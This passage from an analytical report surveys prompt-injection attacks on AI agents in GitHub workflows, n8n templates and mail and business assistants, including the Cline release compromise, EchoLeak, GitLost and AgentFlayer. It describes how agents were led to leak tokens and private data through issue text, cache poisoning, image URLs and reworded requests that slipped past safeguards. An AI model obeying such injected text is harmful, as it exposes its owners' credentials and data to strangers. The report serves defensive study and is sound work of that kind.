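Fendley and colleagues built JAW to test whether an attack would work, so it first has to get the agent to run. The path condition specifies what an event must contain, but its guards are often in several places. In one route through Google's Gemini action, a comment had to begin with a specific mention. The workflow then passed the comment to a second workflow. That workflow called an action in another repository, which started the Gemini program from a third. The guards were in workflow settings, JavaScript code and shell scripts.

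JAW combines these pieces into one graph. It finds agents by looking for a platform's built-in agent component, an action on a list of known agent actions, or code that starts an agent program or calls a model with tools. It then keeps a route to an agent only if an outsider can satisfy the route's path condition.

For each feasible route, JAW builds a test event that meets the conditions and puts harmless markers in the fields an outsider controls. It runs the workflow and checks whether the markers appear in the model's input. It also calls the agent's tools to see which ones work, because the surrounding code may block a tool that appears available to the model. It attempts to hijack the agent only after these checks. An attack on credentials succeeds only if a secret the researchers planted turns up somewhere an attacker could read it. Ordinary matching determines this, so the result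 does not depend on a model to judge success.

These tests are slower than TaintAWI's analysis, which covered all 13,392 workflows in about 12 minutes. Searching for a route took 52 seconds per workflow on average, and the test run took another eight minutes.

The researchers ran everything on copies of the repositories, with invented secrets and with permissions they set themselves. This protected the owners, but a copy could have secrets or permissions that the original lacks.

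The GitHub sample consisted of 112,568 workflows from 55,684 repositories, all with at least one commit in the year before March 2026. Fendley and colleagues judged 4,174 of these workflows hijackable, but they use the word in two ways. In their worked example, a workflow is hijackable if it meets the same three conditions as the labelling agent with a shell tool. Their criteria for a newly discovered vulnerability are stricter and require a complete attack that does harm. They write that all 4,174 "can be successfully hijacked", which suggests the stricter meaning, but they do not report how many workflows reached each stage of testing, so it is hard to tell whether JAW completed an attack on every one.

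### Attacks without the trigger condition

Fendley and colleagues also ran an ablation, removing parts of JAW to see what its attacks depend on. They tested three actions with three models each and ran three trials of up to ten attempts for each of the nine configurations.

The complete version of JAW succeeded in all nine configurations. A version that had to guess the trigger condition succeeded in only one, against Google's action with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. JAW succeeded in eight configurations without knowledge of how the workflow builds its prompt, and in five without its tests of the agent's tools. The trials were few, but the difference between one success and nine is too large to dismiss.

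An owner cannot protect an agent by keeping the trigger condition secret, because anyone can read the workflow files in a public repository and usually also the comments that maintainers use to start the agent. The version that guessed lacked information that a real attacker could look up. The ablation still shows that an attacker who cannot start the run achieves very little, however good the attack text is.

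### The two shares of 3.7%

TaintAWI's 496 confirmed cases are 3.7% of 13,392 workflows, and JAW's 4,174 are 3.7% of 112,568.

| | TaintAWI | JAW |
|---|---|---|
| Workflows examined | Only those that call a listed AI action | All workflows in the sampled repositories |
| Workflows counted | 496 | 4,174 |
| Evidence | A researcher agrees that an outsider can reach the sink | By the stricter definition, a working attack on a copy |
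| Only a maintainer can start the run | Not counted | May count |
| The model has no tools | Counts if a later script uses its answer | Outside the search |
| The agent fetches the outsider's text itself | Not followed | Followed |

The two studies calculate their percentages from very different sets of workflows. Wang and colleagues began with workflows that call an AI action, although some of the actions on their list did not use a language model. Fendley and colleagues included every workflow in their repositories, and most such workflows do ordinary work such as building and testing software. They don't say how many call an agent. The two percentages would measure the same risk only if all 112,568 workflows called one. JAW's share must therefore be well above 3.7% among the workflows that do call an agent.

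*GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026), a newer survey, examined about 196,000 repositories in October 2026 and found 9,265 current workflows that call or configure one of 12 named coding agents, or about 47 for every 1,000 repositories. At that rate, the 55,684 repositories in the JAW study would contain roughly 2,600 agentic workflows, fewer than the 4,174 that Fendley and colleagues judged hijackable.

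The samples differ, so this comparison is only a rough check. GHAgentCI covers repositories with at least 300 commits, including some with no workflows, and JAW recognises more ways of calling an agent. Repositories less than a year old were about three times as likely as older ones to have used an agent in a workflow. But even if the JAW sample had three times as many agentic workflows as GHAgentCI's rate implies, more than half of them would have to be hijackable.

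Indirect triggering is one likely reason for such a high share. If only maintainers can start a workflow, TaintAWI treats the path as blocked, but JAW's attacker can wait for a maintainer to start it. Fendley and colleagues' total of 4,174 does not separate the two kinds of triggering, so it is not the number of workflows that outsiders can start. One of their nine examples starts when somebody labels an issue, which outsiders normally cannot do.

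The tools also differ in how they treat text that the agent retrieves during its run. TaintAWI follows text that the workflow puts into the prompt, whereas JAW also marks text that the agent gets from GitHub. Wang and colleagues recommend giving the agent only an issue's number and letting it fetch the issue with a restricted command. The model still reads the stranger's words, so an attacker could still steer a workflow that followed this advice, but TaintAWI might no longer count it.

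Most of TaintAWI's cases, in turn, involve ai-inference, which has no tools and so falls outside JAW's search. The two lists may have few workflows in common. Their totals don't contradict each other, and neither 3.7% figure is the chance that a given agent is vulnerable.

### Newer evidence from GitHub

Ogenrwot and colleagues also found that 85% of agentic workflows that start from an issue or a comment declare limits on who can trigger them. This is much higher than the 41% of workflows in which TaintAWI found an effective guard, but TaintAWI's figure covers only workflows where it had already traced outside text to a sink. GHAgentCI also excludes general AI utilities. Its data are about five months newer, so some of the difference may come from workflow authors adding checks.

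The 85% counts restrictions that the files declare. Ogenrwot and colleagues did not test these restrictions, and they describe their labels as exploratory, not as security assessments. A declared restriction may still admit the wrong people. Other limits were less common. Only 19% of the same workflows explicitly set permissions for the access token they receive.

Restrictions were also less common on a riskier trigger, pull_request_target. It starts a workflow when someone proposes a change, and it can give the run access to the repository's secrets even if the change comes from a stranger's copy of the project. Of the 327 agentic workflows that use this trigger, 55% restrict who can start them, and nearly 150 have no declared restriction.

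Surveys that search for actions by name are becoming less complete. In the second quarter of 2025, 74% of newly detected agentic workflows used an agent vendor's dedicated action. By the third quarter of 2026, the share was 42%, as more authors called an agent from the command line or used GitHub's own format for agentic workflows. Wang and colleagues searched for action names, so repeating their search would miss more than half of the new workflows.

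### Templates on n8n

Fendley and colleagues also applied JAW to business automation, using all 9,154 public templates on n8n. They judged eight of them hijackable, fewer than one in a thousand. In one, a chat message could alter a database query, and in another, a Telegram message could lead to shell commands.

For *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) collected 6,003 n8n templates that use a model, after removing duplicates. If Fendley and colleagues' collection was similar, about one in 750 templates with a model was hijackable. Many templates give an attacker little to exploit. In 58% of the AI setups that Tang and colleagues catalogued, the model had no tools and, at most, a component that put its answer into a fixed format.

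A model without tools can still affect other services if the workflow passes its answer on. Tang and colleagues traced the steps after each model and found that 68% of the templates could send the model's output to an outside service, such as email, a messaging app or a database. In 27% of all templates, the output could get there without passing through any check or branch. Only 2.8% had a step where a person must approve something before an outside action. Even that figure may overstate how often approval is required, because a template counted if any one of its paths had such a step.

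A path to an outside service is much weaker evidence than a successful hijack. One template in the study checks a Gmail inbox every 15 minutes, sorts new messages and saves replies as drafts. A stranger's email can therefore influence a draft's text but cannot cause it to be sent. Tang and colleagues did not count templates by trigger or test any for injection. Their figures show how often a person has no chance to stop an action, but not how many of these workflows a stranger can start or redirect.

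Templates are also further from actual use than the workflow files in a repository, because a user has to copy a template, connect accounts to it and switch it on. Neither study measured how many people run each template, which could range from none to thousands.

### What workflow files leave out

All these studies use public files, so they can't show how private repositories and company workspaces are set up. Companies may restrict their agents more carefully because they have security staff. Or they may be less careful because strangers can't open issues in their private repositories, and forget that outside text can still reach an agent through customers' emails.

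Even for a public repository, some of the relevant settings are outside the workflow file. The file may name a secret that the owner has never created, or an organisation's policy may block an action that the file calls. *GitInject* (2026), a study that tested attacks on working agent workflows, identifies two decisions that determine whether a successful injection can reach a credential: whether the step that downloads the repository leaves an access token in the working folder, and which commands the agent may run. The file often shows both decisions, but not what the token would allow or whether the owner has since revoked it.

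An agent's instructions may also come from another repository, as they did for at least one workflow in 108 of the 365 projects from which Khelifi and colleagues drew their files. Someone who edits a shared instruction file can change what agents do in many projects the next time those projects update their copies.

Workflows can also influence one another without a direct connection. In Microsoft's .NET project, one agent looks for failed tests every 12 hours and files issues about them. A second agent, on its own schedule, reads those issues and attempts repairs. A third reviews the results and feedback from maintainers, then proposes changes to the other two agents' instructions, and people review those changes. Khelifi and colleagues describe this as an example of maintenance and do not report a flaw in it. But TaintAWI follows data only within a workflow and into any others that the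 workflow calls, so it would not connect the agent that writes an issue with the one that later reads it.

Any count also goes out of date quickly. Ogenrwot and colleagues estimate that 20% of repositories that adopt an agentic workflow no longer have one after three months, and 44% after a year. Some may only have moved the agent to a shared workflow elsewhere, which their tool would record as a removal. Authors also keep editing the workflows they keep. Among the files Khelifi and colleagues could follow for at least 120 days, 78% still received updates in the fourth month. Many of the workflows counted in the May studies have probably changed or disappeared since, and new ones have appeared.

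A workflow file describes what its author intended an agent to do, but researchers need records of actual runs to find out how often strangers start agents and what the agents do next. *GH-AWTrace* (2026) has begun to collect execution logs from GitHub's agentic workflows and link them to the files that produced them. One reason to save the logs is that GitHub keeps them for only a limited time, so evidence of an attack may be gone before anyone looks for it.

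## Incidents and disclosures in public code repositories

In February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of the coding tool Cline. That person probably got in through an issue-sorting agent, but neither of the two main accounts includes a log of the run that would show this. Other cases from public repositories are more fully documented because security researchers staged them, often on copies or with test credentials. None of the researchers' reports describes a theft by a real attacker.

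The severity of each case depends on who could start the run, what outside text reached the agent, what authority the run had, what happened next, and what anyone changed afterwards.

### Cline's issue-sorting agent

Cline is an open-source assistant that developers install as a code editor extension or a command-line program. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow that used Anthropic's action for Claude Code to read and answer each new issue. The fullest account of what was wrong with the workflow is *Clinejection* (2026), by the security researcher Adnan Khan. Cline's own account, Saoud Rizwan's *Post-mortem* (2026), agrees with Khan's about the workflow's settings.

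Any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue, because the maintainers had switched off the action's default check on who triggers it. The workflow pasted the issue's title directly into the prompt. The run's GitHub token could read the repository and write to issues but could not change the code, and the only secret the agent could reach directly was a key for Anthropic's model service. But the agent could run shell commands, edit files and fetch web pages. This made it very similar to the invented labelling agent after that agent's maintainers gave it a shell.

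Khan used his own key and a copy of the repository to test the first step of an attack. He put an instruction in an issue's title, and Claude Opus 4.5 carried it out every time, though he does not say how many times he tried.

### From the issue-sorting run to the release job

A thief with the model key could have run up a bill. The greater danger was a different workflow, which built and published a test version of Cline every night. It held tokens for the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, which distribute editor extensions, and for npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages.

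The two workflows shared a cache. Building software involves downloading many components that rarely change, so GitHub lets a job save them for later jobs to load. All workflows on a repository's main branch can read and write the same cache, even those that don't need it. Someone who could run commands in the issue-sorting job could therefore save altered components for the release job to load. That night, the release job would load and run them as part of its normal work, giving them access to its publishing tokens. GitHub does not let a job overwrite a saved entry, but it deletes old entries when the cache grows too large. Khan found that a November 2025 change to the deletion policy had made the protection against overwriting much weaker.

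The restricted GitHub token made no difference, since a job can write to the cache without any special permission. The release workflow would not have looked dangerous on its own, because it started on a timer, called no language model and read no issues. Under the integrity rule, though, it could be trusted no more than the least trusted job able to fill its cache, and any stranger could influence that job. Wang and colleagues' scanner, TaintAWI, would not have connected that job to the release workflow.

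The tokens for the test version could also publish the real one. The two extension marketplaces issue tokens per publisher rather than per extension, and Cline published both versions under the same publisher. On npm, both versions of the command-line program used the same package. Cline told Khan that requiring a maintainer's approval for production releases had reduced the exposure. That rule applied only to Cline's own release process, and anyone with a publishing token can upload a package without going through it.

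### The unauthorised release

Khan reported the problem privately on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's channel for security reports and by email. He tried again three times over the next five weeks and received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, when strangers had been able to start the agent for 50 days. According to Rizwan, Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials.

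The next day, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold working credentials for Cline's npm and OpenVSX accounts. He passed this on to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked every exposed token. However, staff had deleted the wrong npm token, and the management page they used to check their work showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one.

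At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. Rizwan writes that the program file was identical to the previous release, that OpenClaw is legitimate software, and that the attacker published nothing through the extension marketplaces.

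The number of machines that installed version 2.3.0 is uncertain. *Clinejection*, a wiki page on AI Agent Knowledge Base, reports about 4,000 developer machines, but neither Khan nor Rizwan gives a count. If the figure comes from npm's download counter, it includes automated builds and repeated installations, so fewer machines were affected.

Rizwan calls the effect on users low. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the case as incident 1680, with Cline, its users and software developers as the parties allegedly harmed. It also records Cline's statement that it found no evidence of exposed user data. The harm was small because of what the attacker chose to add. The same token could have delivered malware to everyone who updated during those eight hours.

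### What Khan showed and what the unknown actor did

Khan showed that an issue opened by a stranger could make the agent run commands in a copy of the repository. He worked out the later steps from Cline's public workflow files and his own earlier research on GitHub's cache, and he does not report carrying them out against Cline.

Between 31 January and 3 February, several of Cline's nightly release jobs failed in an unusual way that matched traces left by a cache-attack tool Khan had published. He concluded that someone had tampered with the cache, possibly using his tool. He calls the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it. In his timeline, he writes only that whoever published the package "presumably" exploited the same flaw.

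Some later accounts are less cautious. In *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), the security company Snyk states as fact that the unknown actor exploited the flaw Khan had disclosed. Rizwan describes the flaw and then the use of the stolen token, but does not identify an issue or agent run through which anyone stole it.

The circumstantial evidence is fairly strong. The release jobs failed while the agent was open to strangers, an anonymous person then claimed to hold an npm credential, and an npm credential turned out to work. These events are better evidence that someone stole a token through the nightly job than that someone first hijacked a language model. The main argument for the hijacking is that nobody has pointed to another easy route to the cache.

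Cline has since removed its issue-sorting agents and stopped using caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials. It no longer keeps a long-lived npm token, and each release now relies on proof that a particular workflow run produced it. Staff who replace a credential must test that the old one has stopped working. Rizwan writes that any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell, since giving a shell to an agent that reads public issues amounts to giving one to every GitHub user. David C had recommended assuming this two months earlier.

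### PromptPwnd

In December 2025, Rein Daelman of Aikido Security, which sells scanning tools, publicly warned in *PromptPwnd* about workflows that paste strangers' text into the prompt of an agent with privileged tools and secrets. Cline's maintainers set up their agent this way a few weeks later. The security news site The Hacker News (2026) presents Khan's discovery as building on Daelman's research.

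Daelman's main example came from Google's repository for Gemini CLI, its command-line coding agent. An agent there sorted issues submitted by the public, and the workflow put each issue's title and body into the prompt. The run had access to a Gemini key, a Google Cloud token, and a GitHub token that could change issues and pull requests.

This agent had far fewer tools than Cline's. It could only print text and view, edit or comment on issues, but it could still leak a secret by writing it into a public issue. Daelman's team filed a hostile issue in a private copy of the repository that held only test credentials, and the agent wrote those credentials into the issue's body. Google fixed its workflow within four days of the report. The agent needed to edit issues to do its job but didn't need to read the keys, and a list of permitted commands does not separate these two abilities.

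Aikido also tested Claude Code workflows whose owners had switched off the caller check. Daelman writes that an attacker could almost always get a privileged GitHub token from them, even when the agent fetched the attacker's text itself instead of receiving it in the prompt. He doesn't report the number of trials. If the result holds generally, it weakens Wang and colleagues' advice to pass the agent only an issue's number and let it look up the rest.

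Two of Aikido's broader claims need qualifying. Daelman writes that the problem has "impacted" at least five Fortune 500 companies, but he appears to mean that they had vulnerable workflows, since he describes no attack on any of them. He also describes the work, which attacked a copy of a real workflow, as the first confirmed real-world demonstration in one place and one of the first in another. CyberScoop, a news site, reports that he called it the first evidence of the problem in real software projects.

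### Three agents disclosed in April 2026

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan, with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, disclosed attacks on three agents that run on GitHub. He named the method Comment and Control, which is also the title of the later paper by Fendley and colleagues. The details below come from SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* and Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*.

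| | Claude Code Security Review | Gemini CLI Action | Copilot Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the run | The outsider, by opening a pull request | The outsider, by opening an issue or commenting | The victim, by assigning the outsider's issue to Copilot |
| Outside text | The pull request's title | The issue's title and comments | The issue's body, including text that the page does not display |
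| Credentials exposed | A key for Anthropic's models and a GitHub token | A key for Gemini | Four, including a GitHub token |
| Where they appeared | A comment on the pull request | A public comment on the issue | A change that the agent pushed to the repository |
| Payment to the researchers | $100 | $1,337 | $500 |

The first two are cases of direct triggering. Other repositories with these agents may not have been exposed, because whether a stranger's pull request starts a run with access to secrets depends partly on which GitHub trigger the owner chose.

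Copilot started only after somebody assigned it the issue. The victim could read the issue first, but the hostile part was invisible on the page.

A year before, an outsider could also defeat the maintainer's check on Copilot. Khan's *Copilot or Coconspirator* describes how an outsider could post a harmless issue, wait for a maintainer to assign it to Copilot, and then immediately replace the text, so that Copilot worked on text the maintainer had not approved. On 22 May 2025, GitHub limited what the attacker could do afterwards by preventing pull requests aimed at Copilot's new branch from starting a privileged kind of workflow.

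Anthropic, Google and GitHub all confirmed Guan's findings. Anthropic rated the problem 9.4 out of 10 on the standard severity scale and blocked one command the attack had used. Google added further warnings to the agent's standing instructions. Guan objects that both agents kept more access than their jobs required. He told SecurityWeek that the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work in principle with different wording, but he had not attempted a complete attack after the fix. His criticism of Google is easier to accept without a new test, because a warning in the instructions does not change the agent's tools.

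GitHub classified the finding as a known architectural limitation and, according to Techzine, paid the researchers only after reopening their report. In March it had published a security roadmap with two relevant measures, narrower scopes for secrets and a firewall for outgoing traffic. GitHub therefore seems to have accepted the weakness while disputing that Guan had found a new flaw.

None of the three companies published a security advisory or assigned the problem a CVE number, which would have put it in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* criticises them for this, because people on older versions had no notice of the risk. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026), a security conference report, covers a new set of attacks in which a single malicious issue could compromise workflows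 that use Claude Code, Gemini CLI or OpenAI's Codex. All three vendors released mitigations. Anthropic had changed its practice by August and assigned a CVE number to its part. Organisations that run agents with similar default settings may still be exposed.

### RoguePilot

An authorised person can also start an agent without meaning to. GitHub Codespaces provides ready-made programming workspaces in the cloud, and a developer can open one from an issue to start work on it. Orca Security found that opening a workspace this way immediately sent the issue's description to Copilot as a prompt. Orca named the resulting attack RoguePilot, and the findings became public in February 2026.

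This was also indirect triggering, but a developer who assigns an issue to Copilot has at least chosen to use an agent. Here the developer had asked only for a workspace, and the product turned a stranger's bug report into a request made under the developer's login. The hostile part of the report could again be invisible on the page.

The workspace held a GitHub token that usually allows reading and changing the repository. Copilot was supposed to handle only files in the project's own folder, but Orca's researchers got around this limit by combining several ordinary features of the workspace, and sent the token to a server they controlled. They describe this as a takeover of the repository. The attack was a demonstration, and Orca reports no attacks by others.

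GitHub fixed the problem after Orca reported it, as The Hacker News and SecurityWeek confirm. Orca praises GitHub's cooperation but does not explain what the fix changed. The attack depended on several weaknesses, and removing any one of them might have stopped it. If GitHub only protected the token, strangers could still steer Copilot's first answer. Orca advises vendors not to prompt an agent automatically with text from an issue.

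### GitLost

The agents in the earlier cases disclosed keys and tokens. In July 2026, *GitLost*, by Sasi Levi of Noma Security, described an agent that disclosed the contents of a private repository without needing a stolen credential. The agent ran on GitHub's own format for agentic workflows.

The workflow started whenever an issue was assigned. It gave the agent the issue's title and body, and let it comment on the issue and read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones. Levi's team opened an issue that looked like a routine business request, and an automated rule assigned it. The agent then fetched a file from a private repository and posted its contents in a public comment. The public repository belongs to a Noma account, so no outside organisation lost anything.

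An attacker needs a GitHub account to open an issue and, because strangers cannot assign issues in this configuration, a maintainer or an automated rule to assign it. Levi's statement that an attacker needed no access or credentials is therefore slightly too strong. If a rule assigns issues automatically, anyone whose issue meets its conditions can trigger the agent, as with the labelling agent's "urgent" label. Levi adds that other triggers gave the same result in his tests.

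This run could not alter any code and wrote only a comment. Integrity labels deal with who may influence a change, not who may learn a secret. An owner who set a minimum trust for each action might reasonably allow a comment at trust 0, since a bad one is easy to delete. Once the run has read a private file, however, a public comment can disclose its contents, and deleting the comment doesn't help if somebody has already copied it. The agent met all three conditions of the lethal trifecta, with the comment as its means of communicating externally.

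GitHub had safeguards meant to prevent such a disclosure. Levi got past them by trying different wordings, but he doesn't say how many he tried, so his report doesn't show how often the safeguards work. An owner can avoid relying on them by giving the agent access only to the public repository it serves. A stranger could still hijack the run, but the agent would have nothing private to post.

### Product flaw or configuration choice

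Levi calls GitLost a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product, but the attack would have disclosed nothing if the workflow's own settings had not allowed access to private repositories. The distinction affects the remedy, because a vendor can fix a product once for everyone who updates, while each owner has to fix a configuration separately. Many owners will not hear that they should, as happened with GitHub's template for summarising issues.

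The Cline case is the clearest configuration error. Anthropic's action rejects callers without write access unless the owner allows them, and Rizwan does not blame Anthropic for the choice Cline's maintainers made. RoguePilot is the clearest product flaw, because the developer only opened a workspace in the way GitHub offered. What GitHub calls an "architectural limitation" is harder to classify. GitHub concedes with that term that the cause lies in the design, which only GitHub can change, but owners have to protect themselves until it does.

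Vendors have a reasonable defence. An agent that handles issues has to read them, and Guan himself describes the injected text as context that the agent is designed to process, not a bug. If no model can reliably resist such text, vendors can't fairly be expected to fix each successful wording like an ordinary flaw. But vendors do decide an agent's default access to tools and secrets. Guan's complaint about Anthropic's response concerns this default access, since a security reviewer has little need for a general shell. Owners who widen that access, as Cline's did, take on more of the responsibility.

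### Real harm and unknown frequency

Of these cases, only the Cline incident is known to have put unauthorised software on people's machines. The others are demonstrations, which show that a stranger's text can lead an agent to a secret under stated conditions.

This evidence is of very little use for estimating how many agents have such a path or how often an attempt succeeds. Researchers choose promising targets and publish their successes, usually without reporting how many attempts failed. Several also work for companies that sell protection against the problem. The surveys of workflow files avoid some of this selection bias, but they count vulnerable configurations, not attacks.

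The small number of known victims is also weak evidence. A thief who copies a key has no reason to announce it, and the owner may never check. The odd failures in Cline's release jobs were visible on its public pages from the end of January. Khan noticed them because he was regularly checking whether anyone had exploited the flaw he had reported. If the thief had kept the npm token without using it, the only evidence would have been a few failed jobs and an anonymous email.

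Outsiders attack repositories through issues on a large scale, at least where no agent is involved. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarises research by the security company Radware on at least 83 malicious issues, pull requests and comments in 61 public repositories. Most appeared within 43 minutes on 1 September 2026. They carried hidden shell commands for ordinary workflows that paste such text straight into a script, so the attack did not depend on an AI model. Radware found evidence that the commands ran in two cases, but could not tell whether they had altered any code.

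## Demonstrations on mail, business and browser assistants

Office and browser assistants read strangers' text too, mostly in emails and on web pages. Since 2025, security researchers have shown that such text can make several of these products leak private data. Some runs started when a message arrived, and others started when the user made a routine request or clicked a link that already contained a prompt.

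### Agents that start when a message arrives

In October 2024, Microsoft released a video of an agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio. When a customer emailed a service inbox, the agent looked up the customer's earlier projects, chose a suitable consultant and emailed that person the details, without any employee taking part.

Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security for AI agents, built a simplified copy. The first part of its *AgentFlayer* describes the copy's settings. Any email to the inbox started the agent, which could read a file listing the employee responsible for each account, look up customer records in Salesforce, and send email. The agent therefore met all three conditions of the lethal trifecta.

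The researchers wrote to this inbox as strangers. Their first message got the agent to reply with the names of its files, and another got a list of its tools. The second part of Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes how later messages used those names to obtain the whole file and then dozens of customer records, as many as fit in one email. The file had about ten rows, but the researchers estimate that a single reply could leak about 100. The agent answered within seconds, so an attacker could learn from each reply before writing the next message.

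Microsoft confirmed the problem, rated it critical and paid Zenity $8,000. It issued a fix in April 2025, two months after the report. Zenity's messages then stopped working, and Zenity's tests suggested that Microsoft had mainly added a filter for injected instructions. The researchers expect other wordings to get past the filter, but they don't report a successful attack after the fix.

They also never tested McKinsey's own agent. They state that McKinsey let any email start it, but the real agent may have had protections that the video did not show. In a post advertising its own product for Copilot Studio, Zenity calls the agent in its demonstration misconfigured. *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) expresses wariness of security researchers' reports because so many are overhyped, but calls this one "sobering". The demonstration is good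 evidence of what an agent with these settings would have done in early 2025. Zenity advises owners to list the addresses that may start an agent, which is awkward for an inbox meant to receive mail from new customers.

### Whose credentials the run uses

The stranger in Zenity's demonstration had no Salesforce account, but Copilot Studio's event triggers run on the credentials of the agent's author. Microsoft also requires unattended agents to use those credentials for every action that needs a login.

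According to Microsoft's *Add an event trigger*, authors see a warning about this before they publish such an agent, because its users might reach data they have no permission to see. If the inbox is open, anyone who can send it an email might also reach such data.

Microsoft recommends author credentials for low-risk uses, such as finding a support team's phone number from a postal code. If only certain people should see the data, it recommends having each user sign in. An agent like Zenity's could not follow this advice, because it needed restricted customer records and no user was signed in when an email arrived.

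Microsoft began to offer alternatives in mid-2026. It scheduled a 30 July public preview of triggers that run on an end user's credentials, according to a notice republished on the website itelio. According to another notice on itelio, administrators could block author credentials for all of an agent's tools from 25 August, but this setting is off by default.

These changes could limit the damage considerably. The person who built a customer-service agent may have access to every customer's records, while a support worker may see only a few. But a stranger who emails the agent would still be using somebody else's access.

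### Routine requests to email agents

An assistant that acts only when its user asks can also follow instructions in a stranger's email. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, measured how often this happens. Their attacker can email the victim but has no access to the victim's account, device or agent. The victim then asks the agent to do something ordinary, such as summarize recent mail.

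The researchers first ran a controlled experiment with six language models and four frameworks, which are software kits for building agents. They tried to make each agent do one of four things: send private mail to the attacker, send phishing messages to the victim's contacts, give the user a false answer, or delete messages and clutter the drafts folder. The attack succeeded in 353 of 480 trials (73.5%). It succeeded least often against Claude Sonnet 4.6 (57.5%) and most often against DeepSeek-V3.2 (85%).

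Simpler attacks, which give the agent a competing order, succeeded in 5% to 8% of trials. The strongest existing method succeeded in 33%. Wu and colleagues' messages instead made false claims about the state of the mailbox, so that the harmful action seemed necessary to finish the user's task. Without these claims, the success rate fell to 23%. A low success rate against the simpler attacks is therefore poor evidence that an email agent is safe.

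Wu and colleagues then tested 63 applications from GitHub and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and software. These were the ones, out of 104 candidates, that worked with a test mailbox. They ran all 63 on Gmail with each of the six models, and the compatible ones on ten mail services with GPT-5.2. In each case they sent messages until the agent revealed a private email they had planted.

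The attack eventually succeeded against every combination, after an average of fewer than two messages. The researchers count 870 tests, but the 63 combinations of Gmail and GPT-5.2 appear in both sets with identical results, so there were probably 807 different ones. On Gmail, the attack took 696 messages to succeed 378 times. That is a success rate of 54% per message, which may be enough for an attacker who can keep sending email.

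In 57 of the 63 applications, the agent could act without asking the user to approve each step. This figure describes approval during a run, so it does not show that an outsider could start those agents. The other six required confirmation for sensitive operations. The test's goal was to get a private email to the attacker, so the successes on those six are hard to explain unless somebody approved the sending.

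Wu and colleagues reported the problem to 67 vendors. Twenty-two acknowledged it, and the reports led to 16 CVE numbers, but the flaws had not been fixed when the current version of the paper appeared. The applications came from public code sites, so the results do not directly apply to the assistants that Microsoft and Google build into their mail services.

### Defences for email agents

The same paper compared a range of defences in the controlled setting.

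| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 73.5% |
| Four general prompt defences | Warn the model about outside text or mark where it begins and ends | 71.3% to 72.9% |
| Three detectors | Use a model to look for injected instructions or suspicious claims | 69.6% to 71.0% |
| Specific warning | Tells the agent to distrust unsupported claims about the mailbox | 60.6% |
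| AlignmentCheck | Reviews whether the agent's steps still serve the user's goal | 37.5% |
| Progent | Restricts which tool calls the agent may make for a given task | 26.7% |
| EmailStateGuard | Checks claims about the mailbox with the mail provider, and checks that the action and recipient fit the user's task | 0% |

General warnings made almost no difference, even though they are the easiest defence for a developer to add. The defences that checked the agent's proposed actions worked much better, which supports David C's advice to restrict tools with ordinary code.

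The 0% result may not hold for other attacks, because Wu and colleagues designed EmailStateGuard specifically to stop their own. An attacker could use a pretext unrelated to the state of the mailbox. The recipient check might still stop the agent from sending private mail to a stranger, but the experiment did not test other pretexts.

The researchers ran 120 of their messages through four popular spam and phishing classifiers, and each flagged fewer than 10% of them.

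### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, answers a question by first searching the user's mail, files and chats for relevant text, which it adds to the prompt. This search can bring a stranger's email from outside the company into the run, even when the user's question isn't about email.

Aim Labs, a security research group, used this in an attack it called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). The group's email covered many common office topics, so Copilot would retrieve it for many different questions (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*). If an employee asked how to arrange leave, for example, Copilot would read the attacker's instructions along with the company's own documents.

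The instructions made Copilot put sensitive information into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker. Copilot's filter for injected instructions and its restrictions on outside links and images all failed to prevent this.

Ravia writes that the attack does not rely on specific user behaviour. Reddy and Gujral (2025) specify in *EchoLeak*, a case study from George Washington University, that the victim must use Copilot at least occasionally. Emails alone could not trigger the leak, and the attacker could not choose when the run happened or what the user asked.

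Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Labs published its findings, and reported that the flaw had affected no customers. Reddy and Gujral mention that Microsoft reportedly also added options to keep external messages out of Copilot's context in some settings. These options resemble Biba's strict integrity model and have the same drawback. When external messages are excluded, Copilot can't use a client's email to answer a question about that client.

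Reddy and Gujral regard EchoLeak as the first known case of prompt injection leading to actual data theft from a production system, although nobody is known to have used it against a real victim. Willison (2025) describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Its main advance was that the victim only had to do something ordinary. In the earlier attacks that Ravia compares it with, the user had to direct the assistant to the hostile content, or the attacker could steal only a narrow range of data.

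### Sales enquiries in Salesforce

A stranger can get text into a company's records through a web form as easily as through an email. Capsule Security, another security company, demonstrated this with Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for business agents. According to an account on longform.social, the researchers put instructions into a public form for sales enquiries. When an employee later asked the agent to review the enquiry, it retrieved many customers' records and emailed them to an outside address.

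Salesforce acknowledged the injection but called the leak "configuration-specific", because customers could have required a person to approve such actions. The news site Claw Times reports that the company later fixed that scenario and made human confirmation the default for agents' email actions. If that report is right, Salesforce accepted some responsibility for the default while still treating the original problem as a result of customers' choices.

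### Browser agents

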